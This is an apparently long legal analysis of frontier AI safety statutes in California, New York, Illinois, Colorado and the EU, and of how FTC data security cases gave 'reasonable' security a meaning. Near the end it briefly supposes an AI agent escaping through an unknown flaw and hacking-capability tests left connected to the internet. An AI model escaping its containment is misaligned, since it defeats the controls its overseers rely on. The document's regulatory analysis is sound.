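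An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. If the developer promised two days of testing and tested for two days, the auditor should find compliance, even if two days is far too short. But if the developer promised "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what counts as appropriate. Published audit reports could gradually give such words a shared meaning, even if few disputes reach a court.

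The Attorney General may learn less than the auditor. Under the Illinois act, the developer gives the state a redacted copy of the report. It must also grant access on request, but that access is subject to redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the auditor's full report.

### The European Union's direct duties

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model-safety duties to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". It presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

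Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. None of these phrases sets a numerical standard. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws, because it includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

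These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance, but the duties come from the Act itself.

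| Law | Who has the main duties | Most open-ended wording | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" | California Attorney General | 10% of the training computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | "approaches", "foreseeable and material risk" | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
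| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | "in detail", "foreseeable and material risk" | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | "approaches", "substantially complied" | Illinois Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
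| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "assess and mitigate", "adequate" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

SB 1047 and the EU Act are the most open-ended, because a regulator or court has to decide how much safety is enough. The three state laws in force or on their way combine a management-based duty with fairly precise reporting rules. New York's is the most rule-like of the three, and its regulations could make it more so.

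None of the three state laws specifies how to count violations of a framework. If a developer skips a promised check before 200 test runs, that could count as one violation or 200. In California, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. If a court counted each run separately, the penalties would be a much stronger deterrent than they appear in the table.

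### What became of Colorado's duty

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of "high-risk" AI systems and on businesses that used them for decisions such as hiring and lending. The duty was to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, not to prevent catastrophe. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the act also required documentation, risk management programs and impact assessments to give effect to that duty.

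Businesses objected, and the state's governor and attorney general urged lawmakers to amend the act. The legislature first moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group appointed by the governor then proposed a replacement in mid-March, and lawmakers adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

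The new law eliminates the reasonable care duty, mandatory risk management programs, and annual impact assessments (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the remaining duties are mainly disclosure and recordkeeping, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company, x.AI, delays it.

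Colorado's new AI law still contains a vague standard, although Shook, Hardy & Bacon says the change simplifies compliance by removing "vague standards". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new duties apply when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, and somebody will have to decide how much influence is material. That phrase determines which decisions the law covers, whereas the old duty of reasonable care determined how carefully a company had to behave. No court ever applied the old duty, so Colorado's experience is evidence that reasonable care is politically hard to keep, but it doesn't show whether a state could have enforced it.

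### Checkable promises or vague ones?

A framework that a developer writes for itself is in effect a rule that binds one company, and it could solve two of the problems with open-ended standards. The developer can hardly complain that it lacked fair notice of its own promise. And the state can prove a breach by comparing the framework with what the company did, without first establishing what a reasonable developer would have done.

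This works only if the promise is precise. Consider three ways a developer might write about the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026:

| Promise in the framework | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We disconnect every hacking test from the internet and record a check of the connection before each run." | That a test was connected, or that a record is missing |
| "We isolate hacking tests in a manner appropriate to the risk." | That the isolation was inappropriate, which is close to proving a lack of reasonable care |
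| "We consider isolation among other measures when planning hacking tests." | That nobody considered it |

All three arguably describe an approach, but the first exposes the developer to far more liability. A company that makes the first promise and accidentally leaves three tests out of a thousand connected has broken its framework. A company that makes the third promise, thinks about isolation and leaves all thousand connected has kept its framework, although its testing was much more dangerous. Companies' lawyers will notice this and recommend words like "may", "consider" and "where appropriate".

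The Attorney General could argue that a developer with an empty framework never published a compliant document. All three laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a statement of good intentions contains no protocols. New York's "in detail" requirement strengthens the argument. It would probably succeed against a framework that skipped a topic or contained only slogans, but it would be much weaker against a long, careful description that left every important decision to management.

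The ban on false statements helps a little. A developer that publicly claims to isolate every test is liable if the claim is materially false, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. But a vague claim is harder to prove false, so this ban also favors companies that say less.

Companies also face pressure not to publish weak or evasive frameworks. Customers, employees and journalists read these documents and may lose some trust in a company that publishes an evasive one. The three state laws also leave other legal duties intact, so a person injured by a model could still sue for negligence and use a weak framework as evidence. Both pressures depend on what people do independently of these laws.

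SB 1047 dealt with the problem by requiring objective and specific protocols, but the later laws left that requirement out. This is probably the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 that matters most for enforcing a framework. A legislature that disliked the duty of reasonable care could have dropped that duty and kept this requirement.

### When a developer weakens its framework

The same three laws let a developer weaken its framework without a regulator's approval. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to be persuasive, so a developer could justify dropping a safeguard by saying that its competitors release models without it.

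A developer that finds a promise in its framework inconvenient can remove the promise before breaking it, but changing the framework in June doesn't excuse a breach in May.

The 30-day period for publishing changes also leaves unclear which version of a framework binds a company before the revision is published. Suppose a framework promises outside testers four weeks with every new model. On June 1 the company shortens this to one week, on June 10 it releases a model after one week of testing, and on June 30 it publishes the revised framework with its reasons. The Attorney General could argue that the company broke its promise because the four-week version was still the published framework on June 10. The company would reply that the law allows 30 days for publication because a change can take effect before it is published. A legislature could settle this by providing that a weaker version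 takes effect only after publication.

The company couldn't keep the change entirely secret in the meantime. By the time it released the new model, it would have to issue a report summarizing how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfill its framework. A misleading summary could itself be a violation.

Under SB 1047, a developer could also have changed its protocol and published the new version within 30 days, without giving a reason. But it would still have owed reasonable care, and a court could have treated a weaker protocol as evidence of a breach. The EU's duties likewise stay the same when a developer changes its own documents, although open-ended duties are harder to interpret than specific promises.

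### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law could preempt, or displace, all the American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and presidential advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. The White House published those recommendations in March 2026, urging Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

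In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act seem to fit that description. A freeze starting in early 2027 would still be in force when Illinois first requires developers to hire auditors.

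Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft included its own twice-yearly audits and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress would be reviving the kind of duty that California's governor vetoed and Colorado repealed. The blocking power would let officials act before a breach instead of seeking a penalty afterward, but they would have to decide what "unsafe" means before a model's release, when there is least evidence.

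Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model with the same core template. For frontier safety, the state laws are closer to that description than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues describe. A company could write one framework to New York's more demanding wording and use it in California, New York and Illinois, although supporters of preemption often argue that companies can't comply with many different state laws at once. The company would still face different reporting deadlines, since New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for most incidents and California allows 15 days.

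Both congressional proposals were drafts, and the state laws stand unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down. The states have also prepared for federal rules that don't preempt their laws. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal scheme. Illinois accepts compliance with designated federal requirements in place of its whole act, but only if those requirements include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

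## How did "reasonable" data security come to mean something?

Courts have had little time to interpret the new AI safety laws, but data security offers a longer record. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has enforced a duty to protect customers' data with "reasonable" security for more than twenty years. It derived that duty from a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which does not mention data or computers.

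### An old ban and a three-part test

In 1914 Congress prohibited "unfair methods of competition". A Senate committee considered listing the unfair methods but gave up because businesses could invent others even if the law named twenty. In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against practices that harmed consumers, not only those that harmed competitors. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted this history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) and concluded that Congress had deliberately left the FTC to develop the idea of unfairness.

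The FTC's first data security cases, from 2002 on, all alleged deception, according to DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a 2024 study from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In these cases, the FTC alleged that a company had promised good security and had not provided it. Enforcing an AI developer's safety framework works in much the same way, and likewise favors companies that promise little. A few years after the first cases, the FTC also began to call poor security unfair, which it could do whatever the company had promised.

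By then "unfair" had a legal test. In the 1970s the FTC had used the word in a controversial campaign to regulate children's advertising, and Congress asked for a clearer account of it. The FTC replied with a policy statement in 1980, and in 1994 Congress wrote the main points into 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC can call a practice unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
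- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

Under an older version of the test, the FTC also considered whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous. It dropped that as a separate ground in its 1980 statement, so it doesn't have to show that a company meant any harm.

The Third Circuit treats the test as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. To use invented numbers, suppose a company holds records on 10 million people, a breach would cost each of them $2 on average, and closing the accounts of former employees would cost $50,000 a year. If closing the accounts cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 1%, it prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year, and leaving them open looks unfair. If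 it cuts the chance from 0.3% to 0.1%, it prevents only $40,000, and the company may leave them open. The test is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows these probabilities.

### From a breach to a published lesson

The FTC applied the test in its case against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, hackers got into the company's systems at the end of 2021 with the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The FTC says one hacker could reach the personal data of 10.1 million students.

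The complaint follows the statute closely. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* reports that the FTC alleged substantial injury and said Illuminate could have prevented it with "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures". The students could hardly have protected themselves, since their schools had chosen the software. The FTC added two counts of deception, one about Illuminate's promises of reasonable security and one about its promise of prompt breach notice. Illuminate took two years to notify some school districts.

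A data security case usually begins when the FTC learns of a breach. Its staff investigate, and the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint, which lists what the company failed to do. Nearly every company then signs a consent order. Becker (2020), in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, explains that companies want to limit the damage to their business and often settle before the public has heard of a complaint. The FTC may publish the complaint and the order on the same day.

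The public then has 30 days to comment. For Illuminate, the FTC (2025) set a deadline of January 5, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked for stricter limits on the data the company could keep. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the final order, issued in June, includes many of the group's suggestions. Illuminate must now run a security program, collect and keep less data, and delete what it doesn't need. The order lasts ten years, whereas the FTC's earlier security orders typically lasted twenty.

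Illuminate paid no fine. The FTC (2026) told a commenter that it cannot seek civil penalties for violations of the general ban, but that it may seek them if Illuminate violates the order. A first offender therefore faces no fine for breaching the open-ended duty. The consent order gives a single company a more specific version of that duty, backed by possible civil penalties.

Other companies learn from these cases too. Boshell's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* describes how the FTC collected the lessons of its orders in a 2015 guide, *Start with Security*, and expanded on them in blog posts two years later. Private lawyers also collect these lessons for their clients. Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder* presents the order as a "succinct list" of what the FTC now considers reasonable.

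A settlement binds only the company that signs it. But in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that FTC settlements work much like the decisions of common law courts, which build up the law one case at a time. Solove and Hartzog (2018) restated the argument, writing that the FTC's complaints are not binding precedent but follow a coherent and consistent approach based on industry standards.

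Companies have practical reasons to treat FTC settlements as guidance. There are very few court judgments to consult instead, and the agency that brought the earlier cases decides whether to bring new ones. The FTC also cites its own cases. In its 2022 complaint against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, it pointed out that its 2018 complaint against Uber, which ended in a settlement, had already publicized the danger of reusing passwords and of leaving access keys in code on GitHub.

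### What 47 cases have in common

DFRLab began with 306 cases that the FTC's online library labels as consumer protection cases about privacy and security. It kept 47, dating from 2002 to 2024. Each involved a vulnerability in an information system or an outsider's break-in, which ruled out physical theft, careless disposal and dishonest insiders. The FTC relied only on the general ban in each case, not on special laws such as those for children's or financial data. Three of the 47 concerned a specific false claim, for instance about encryption, so DFRLab looked for unreasonable practices in the other 44.

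| What the FTC said the company did wrong | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Stored personal data without encryption | 20 |
| Left commonly known or foreseeable weaknesses open | 17 |
| Failed to monitor or limit access to its network | 14 |
| Failed to train its staff adequately | 12 |
| Failed to test or audit its systems | 11 |
| Allowed weak passwords | 10 |
| Lacked an adequate written security program | 10 |
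| Kept data it no longer needed | 10 |
| Failed to oversee its service providers | 8 |
| Didn't use multifactor authentication | 3 |

These are allegations, and the FTC chose which companies to pursue, so the counts are better evidence of what the agency objects to than of how often companies make each mistake. Still, the complaints repeatedly allege the same mistakes. Nine complaints, spread over about two decades, involve SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text.

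The study also shows how the FTC argues that a practice was unreasonable. The FTC says the company should have foreseen the danger, because experts had warned of it or other companies had suffered the same attack. In its complaint against the clothing company Guess, the FTC noted that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997. The FTC also argues that a remedy was cheap. It told TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, that free software for protecting login details had existed since 2008. In practice, a precaution becomes part of reasonable security once the danger is well known and the fix costs little.

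The list changes with the technology. Multifactor authentication, which asks for something beyond a password, such as a code from a phone, appears only in complaints from 2022 on. Other items drop off the list. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, the FTC criticized companies for not requiring people to change their passwords periodically. Researchers then found that forced changes didn't improve security, the FTC published a post in 2016 advising companies to rethink them, and no later complaint mentions them. Nobody had to amend a law to make this change, but a company that had stopped forcing password changes in 2010, before the research, would have risked a complaint even though it was right.

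### Wyndham's fair notice defense

Wyndham was one of the few companies that fought back. It licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and linked their reservation and payment systems to its own network. In April 2008 hackers got into one hotel's network, guessed logins until they reached an administrator's account, and took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts. They attacked again in March 2009 with the same malware, but Wyndham didn't notice for two months. It learned of a third break-in, late that year, from a credit card company. The FTC counted over 619,000 affected consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

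According to the complaint, one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for remote access to a system made by the company Micros. Another ran an operating system that had not received a security update in more than three years. Wyndham's privacy policy promised "industry standard practices".

The FTC sued in 2012, and Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim. It argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. It also argued that if the FTC could regulate cybersecurity, the agency could regulate the locks on hotel doors and sue supermarkets that are slow to sweep up banana peels. The Third Circuit replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left so many peels on the floor that 619,000 customers fell.

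Wyndham also argued that Congress would have had no reason to pass narrower laws on data security if the FTC already had a general power. The court disagreed because those laws did other things, such as ordering the FTC to write regulations or relaxing the conditions for doing so.

Wyndham's remaining argument was that it lacked fair notice. It said the FTC had never told it which precautions the law required, and claimed a right to know this with "ascertainable certainty". Courts apply that demanding test when they defer to an agency's interpretation, because companies have trouble predicting what the agency will decide. It can choose any reasonable reading of an unclear law, including a strict one, and a new administration may choose differently. But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation deserved deference in its case. If so, judges had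 to interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant rather than of the FTC's interpretation.

An ordinary civil statute regulating business fails to give fair notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Wyndham had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful under the three-part test. The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases, but said due process doesn't entitle a company to a law without them.

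On the facts alleged, Wyndham was far from a borderline case. The FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption at all for some customer files, not just weak firewalls or weak encryption. The court added that the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second break-in. A 2007 FTC guidebook had also advised against many of the same practices.

Before the first attack on Wyndham, the FTC had also issued four or five complaints about unfair security. The court compared one of them, a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, with the Wyndham complaint. The FTC had accused CardSystems of storing data in a vulnerable form, neglecting simple defenses against known attacks, allowing weak passwords, failing to separate its computers from each other and the internet, and failing to detect intruders. It made a closely matching allegation against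 Wyndham on each point.

The court gave settlements a smaller role than Solove and Hartzog do. It agreed with Wyndham that consent orders, which admit no liability and address future conduct, did little to clarify what the statute requires. It found the complaints more useful because they showed what the commissioners believed to be unlawful and so warned companies with similar practices. The judges still had doubts, and at the hearing they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult its complaints and orders for guidance. The agency's lawyer could offer no example.

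*Wyndham* is also weaker authority than its tone suggests, because the appeal came before any trial. The court took the FTC's allegations as true and did not decide whether the company's security was in fact unfair. A company with decent but imperfect precautions would have a better fair notice defense than Wyndham did. However, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision (2024) stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so fewer companies can now ask for ascertainable certainty about what a statute means.

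### The same duty in other laws

A company that distrusts the FTC's settlements can find much the same advice elsewhere. In *The Duty of Data Security* (2019), the law professor William McGeveran found that separate legal sources had converged on similar security duties.

Boshell's comparison of state laws supports this. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies and Alabama's breach notification law both call for companies to assess their risks and supervise their vendors, as the FTC's orders do. Massachusetts is more specific and requires companies to encrypt personal information on laptops, but it also requires "reasonable" monitoring and "reasonably up-to-date" software. Solove and Hartzog see a similar approach in the FTC's Safeguards Rule for financial companies.

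The drafters of these laws could read each other's work and the same technical standards, so their agreement doesn't prove that the shared list is the right one. But the agreement does make the duty easier to predict, and it means that several authorities can enforce the duty, some of which can obtain money. Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* reports that a pediatric health network and its technology manager paid two states $2.7 million over a lack of "common" security measures.

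### The case against law by settlement

Becker thinks that companies still lack fair notice. By Becker's account, all but one of the FTC's data security cases ended in a settlement or with the FTC dropping the matter, so hardly anyone has tested the agency's theories. In its complaints, the FTC typically alleges that a number of practices, "taken together", were unreasonable, without weighting them, so a company that has fixed half of them can't tell whether it has done enough. The security assessments that companies must obtain under FTC orders might help, but outsiders can get them only through a freedom of information request, and the public versions contain little detail.

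Solove and Hartzog reply that the FTC's cases are no vaguer than many other areas of law and are easier to read than most. The agency takes its idea of good security from widely used technical standards, such as NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, which companies can also read. They also observe that industry asks for duties that are both specific and flexible, and can't have both.

This answers only part of the objection. A company can find out what good security looks like, but it can't learn from settlements the minimum the law requires, because each complaint describes a company that fell short, usually in many ways at once. Only a decision in favor of a company with mediocre security would show that minimum, and settling ends a case before there is a decision.

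Becker also objects that the FTC judges security in hindsight. It generally investigates after a breach, looks for the measure that would have stopped it, and asks why the company didn't take it. The FTC pursued LabMD, a medical laboratory with firewalls, staff training and network monitoring, after a billing manager's file-sharing program exposed a file on 9,300 patients. LabMD later defeated the FTC's order in court. A company with terrible security may never hear from the agency if it is lucky enough to avoid a breach. In the invented example above, closing old accounts prevented only $40,000 of expected harm if a breach was very unlikely, but after a breach few people would believe it had been that unlikely.

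The statute lets the FTC act before an injury occurs, since it covers practices that are "likely to cause" one. The agency has settled with the ticket seller Fandango and the finance company Credit Karma over mobile apps that left data vulnerable despite assurances of security. But it finds most of its cases through breaches, and with about forty people working on privacy and data security in 2019, it could not have inspected many companies that had no breach. Judging Wyndham in hindsight did it little injustice, because it could have fixed its passwords for almost nothing. The objection to hindsight is much stronger for a company like LabMD that did several things right.

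Becker's broadest charge is that the FTC is making policy that Congress never chose. Becker would have Congress adopt one private security standard as a minimum and let the FTC write further rules only for new threats or for industries with unusual problems. Defenders of the FTC can point out that Congress considered listing unfair practices in 1914 and chose to delegate the question to the agency instead, though it did not have data security in mind.

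Policy that an agency makes alone is also easier to undo. In September 2026, the FTC unanimously withdrew a Biden-era policy statement (Johnson, 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*). Its data security cases have been steadier. DFRLab found no long gaps in them between 2002 and 2024, despite changes of administration, and the Illuminate case continues the pattern.

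In the meantime, Becker suggests that companies comment on proposed orders to make the FTC explain itself. The Illuminate order shows that comments can have an effect. But EPIC wanted the order to be stricter, and a comment on the remedy doesn't test whether the company broke the law.

### What carries over to AI

The recent FTC case closest to AI safety is against Illusory Systems, a cryptocurrency company that does business as Nomad and ran software for moving digital assets between networks. The FTC alleges that in June 2022, Nomad responded to a security audit by introducing new code that it had not tested adequately. Hackers began exploiting a flaw in the code on August 1. According to the FTC, they took $186 million, and consumers permanently lost about $100 million of it. The agency also says Nomad had received warnings about inadequate testing. It proposed a consent order in December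 2025. Inside Privacy describes the FTC's theory as being that Nomad failed to use reasonable software development practices. A duty to test software properly before releasing it is very close to what legislators want from AI developers.

AI regulators will probably have few cases to work with, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The FTC had only 47 data security cases in 22 years, even though it could draw from the whole economy. *Wyndham* suggests that a few cases may be enough for fair notice, since the court relied on four or five complaints and a guidebook. But those complaints were useful because companies kept making the same mistakes. The next developer may learn very little from a case about an AI agent that escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

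Some AI failures are likely to repeat. Accidentally leaving a hacking test connected to the internet resembles using "micros" as a password, because the danger is now well known and easy to check for. A developer that did it in 2027 would have a weak fair notice defense. Even a developer that deliberately connected its tests in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic published its list of precautions, would find the defense harder under *Wyndham* than it first appears. Showing that nobody had prohibited the practice would not be enough, because a court would ask whether a company testing an agent's ability to break into computers could foresee that a court might find an open connection careless.

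The developer would answer that *Wyndham* doesn't bind the courts of California, New York or Illinois. It would also point out that the *Wyndham* court said a civil law with "quasi-criminal" penalties may have to be clearer, and argue that fines of up to $3 million per violation are such penalties.

The decision to release a model has less in common with the FTC's past cases. Much of the meaning of "reasonable" security came from mature technical standards and years of expert warnings about known attacks, and much less of either exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Expert opinion may also reverse faster than it did on passwords, while a case takes years. The FTC's complaint against Illuminate came almost four years after the breach. After a similar delay, an AI case would offer guidance about models that nobody uses anymore.

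Another reason the FTC's own test fits catastrophic risk badly is that it requires an injury that has happened or is "likely". A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening may be well worth preventing, but it is hard to call likely. The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in the state AI laws can more easily cover such cases.

An AI regulator could at least avoid one of the FTC's early mistakes by publishing its complaints within months, explaining which failures mattered most, and telling developers from the start that it expects them to read the complaints.

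## Why have courts thrown out some data security orders and fines?

A safety duty can be clear enough for a statute but too vague for the order that enforces it. In *Wyndham*, the FTC overcame the objection that the ban on unfair practices gave a careless company no fair notice. But a regulator that proves a violation still needs a remedy, often an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The FTC can also issue a cease and desist order, which works in much the same way. Disobeying either can be very expensive, so courts require more exact wording in an order than in a statute.

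### A leak, a dismissal and a reversal

In 2005 the file-sharing program LimeWire was installed on the LabMD billing manager's computer, against the laboratory's policy. The manager had shared the whole "My Documents" folder with a network with at least two million users at any time. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 patients.

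A data security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

The FTC's 2013 complaint listed seven kinds of precautions LabMD had failed to take, from training its staff to updating its operating systems. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the agency, dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that LabMD's security caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. They found that disclosing the file was itself a privacy injury, and that leaving it exposed on LimeWire had been likely to cause substantial injury.

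The commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order also required an outside professional to assess the program every two years for twenty years. LabMD had stopped testing samples when the order was issued, but it still held patients' records. *Policing Cyberspace* (Whall, 2019) reports that the company had run up more than half a million dollars in legal fees by 2013. LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the order.

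### The contempt hearing that the court imagined

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, the court threw out a data security order in June 2018. Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and considered only whether the order was enforceable.

The FTC can enforce a cease and desist order by suing for a civil penalty, which in 2018 could reach $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. To enforce an injunction, it asks the court to hold the company in contempt, meaning to sanction it for disobedience. The company must then defend itself at a "show cause" hearing. The FTC must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. It must also prove that the company was able to comply.

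Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires an injunction to state its terms "specifically" and to describe the acts it requires or forbids "in reasonable detail". The FTC Act has no such requirement for cease and desist orders, but Judge Tjoflat held them to the same level of detail because the penalties for violating them are just as severe and the Supreme Court had warned the FTC in 1965 that its prohibitions should be "clear and precise".

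To test the LabMD order, the judge treated it as an injunction and imagined the FTC trying to enforce it:

1. The FTC argues that LabMD's program lacks some measure, "x", and so is not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x. An equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does.
3. The judge checks the order to see which expert is right, but the order doesn't mention x. The FTC therefore can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence.

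A judge who told LabMD to adopt x anyway would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC could then return to demand y, and later z. Tjoflat compared this to making the FTC LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer.

The FTC had already had similar trouble with advertising orders that require companies to have a "reasonable basis" for their claims. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* (2018) reports that in contempt proceedings against Bayer and Lane Labs, the agency struggled to define that phrase precisely enough to meet its burden of proof.

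Courts choose between experts on reasonable care in every contested negligence trial, but a plaintiff can win there with an expert who is only slightly more convincing than the defendant's. A contempt hearing requires stronger proof. The hypothetical is weaker where competent experts would agree. If LabMD had responded to the order by posting all its patient files on a public website, nobody could seriously have called its program reasonably designed. Because the court vacated the whole order, the FTC could not have used it even against such a blatant violation.

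The court did not decide whether LabMD's security had been unfair, or whether a privacy injury without financial loss is enough for an unfairness case. But it wrote that a practice is unfair only if it violates a policy already established in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, and that the FTC seemed to be relying on the law of negligence. Whall regards the court's discussion of the FTC's authority as dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the result and don't bind later courts. Whall also argues that the decision restricts the FTC's remedies too much.

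Under the ruling, a regulator can still get an injunction if it identifies a particular failure and names the fix. Tjoflat wrote that if the complaint had been only about LimeWire, the result might have been an enforceable order to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs".

### A fine for breaking a rule that asked for little

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lost a case for nearly the opposite reason. Its encryption rule was definite enough to apply but required less than HHS thought.

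The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas lost three unencrypted devices holding patients' data. In 2012 a thief took a faculty member's laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000. In 2013 a visiting researcher misplaced another drive with data on nearly 3,600. HHS fined the center $4,348,000, but after the center went to the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, the department conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. The court vacated the entire fine in January 2021. Judge Oldham (2021) gave four reasons in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*.

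The first was the wording of the encryption rule. It requires health organizations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" electronic patient data, unless they can explain why encryption isn't reasonable and appropriate for them. M.D. Anderson had a written policy that employees must encrypt confidential data on portable devices, gave them a tool to do so, and trained them to use it. The court held that this was "a mechanism", even though three people had not used it. Oldham gave the example of an organization that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, which would break the rule on HHS's reading if the factory accidentally missed three of them.

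If M.D. Anderson had been under a duty to take reasonable care with patient data, HHS could have argued that it should have enforced its policy better. The encryption rule did not specify how well the mechanism had to work, so HHS could not make that argument under it. A promise of "a process for isolating hacking tests" in an AI developer's safety framework would also fail to specify how well the process had to work.

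HHS also fined M.D. Anderson under a separate rule against disclosing patient data, on the theory that any loss of control over data is a disclosure. The court held instead that disclosure requires an act by the organization and a recipient outside it, and HHS conceded that it couldn't prove anyone outside had received the data. When HHS objected that this reading would make the rule hard to enforce, Oldham answered that HHS could propose a different rule.

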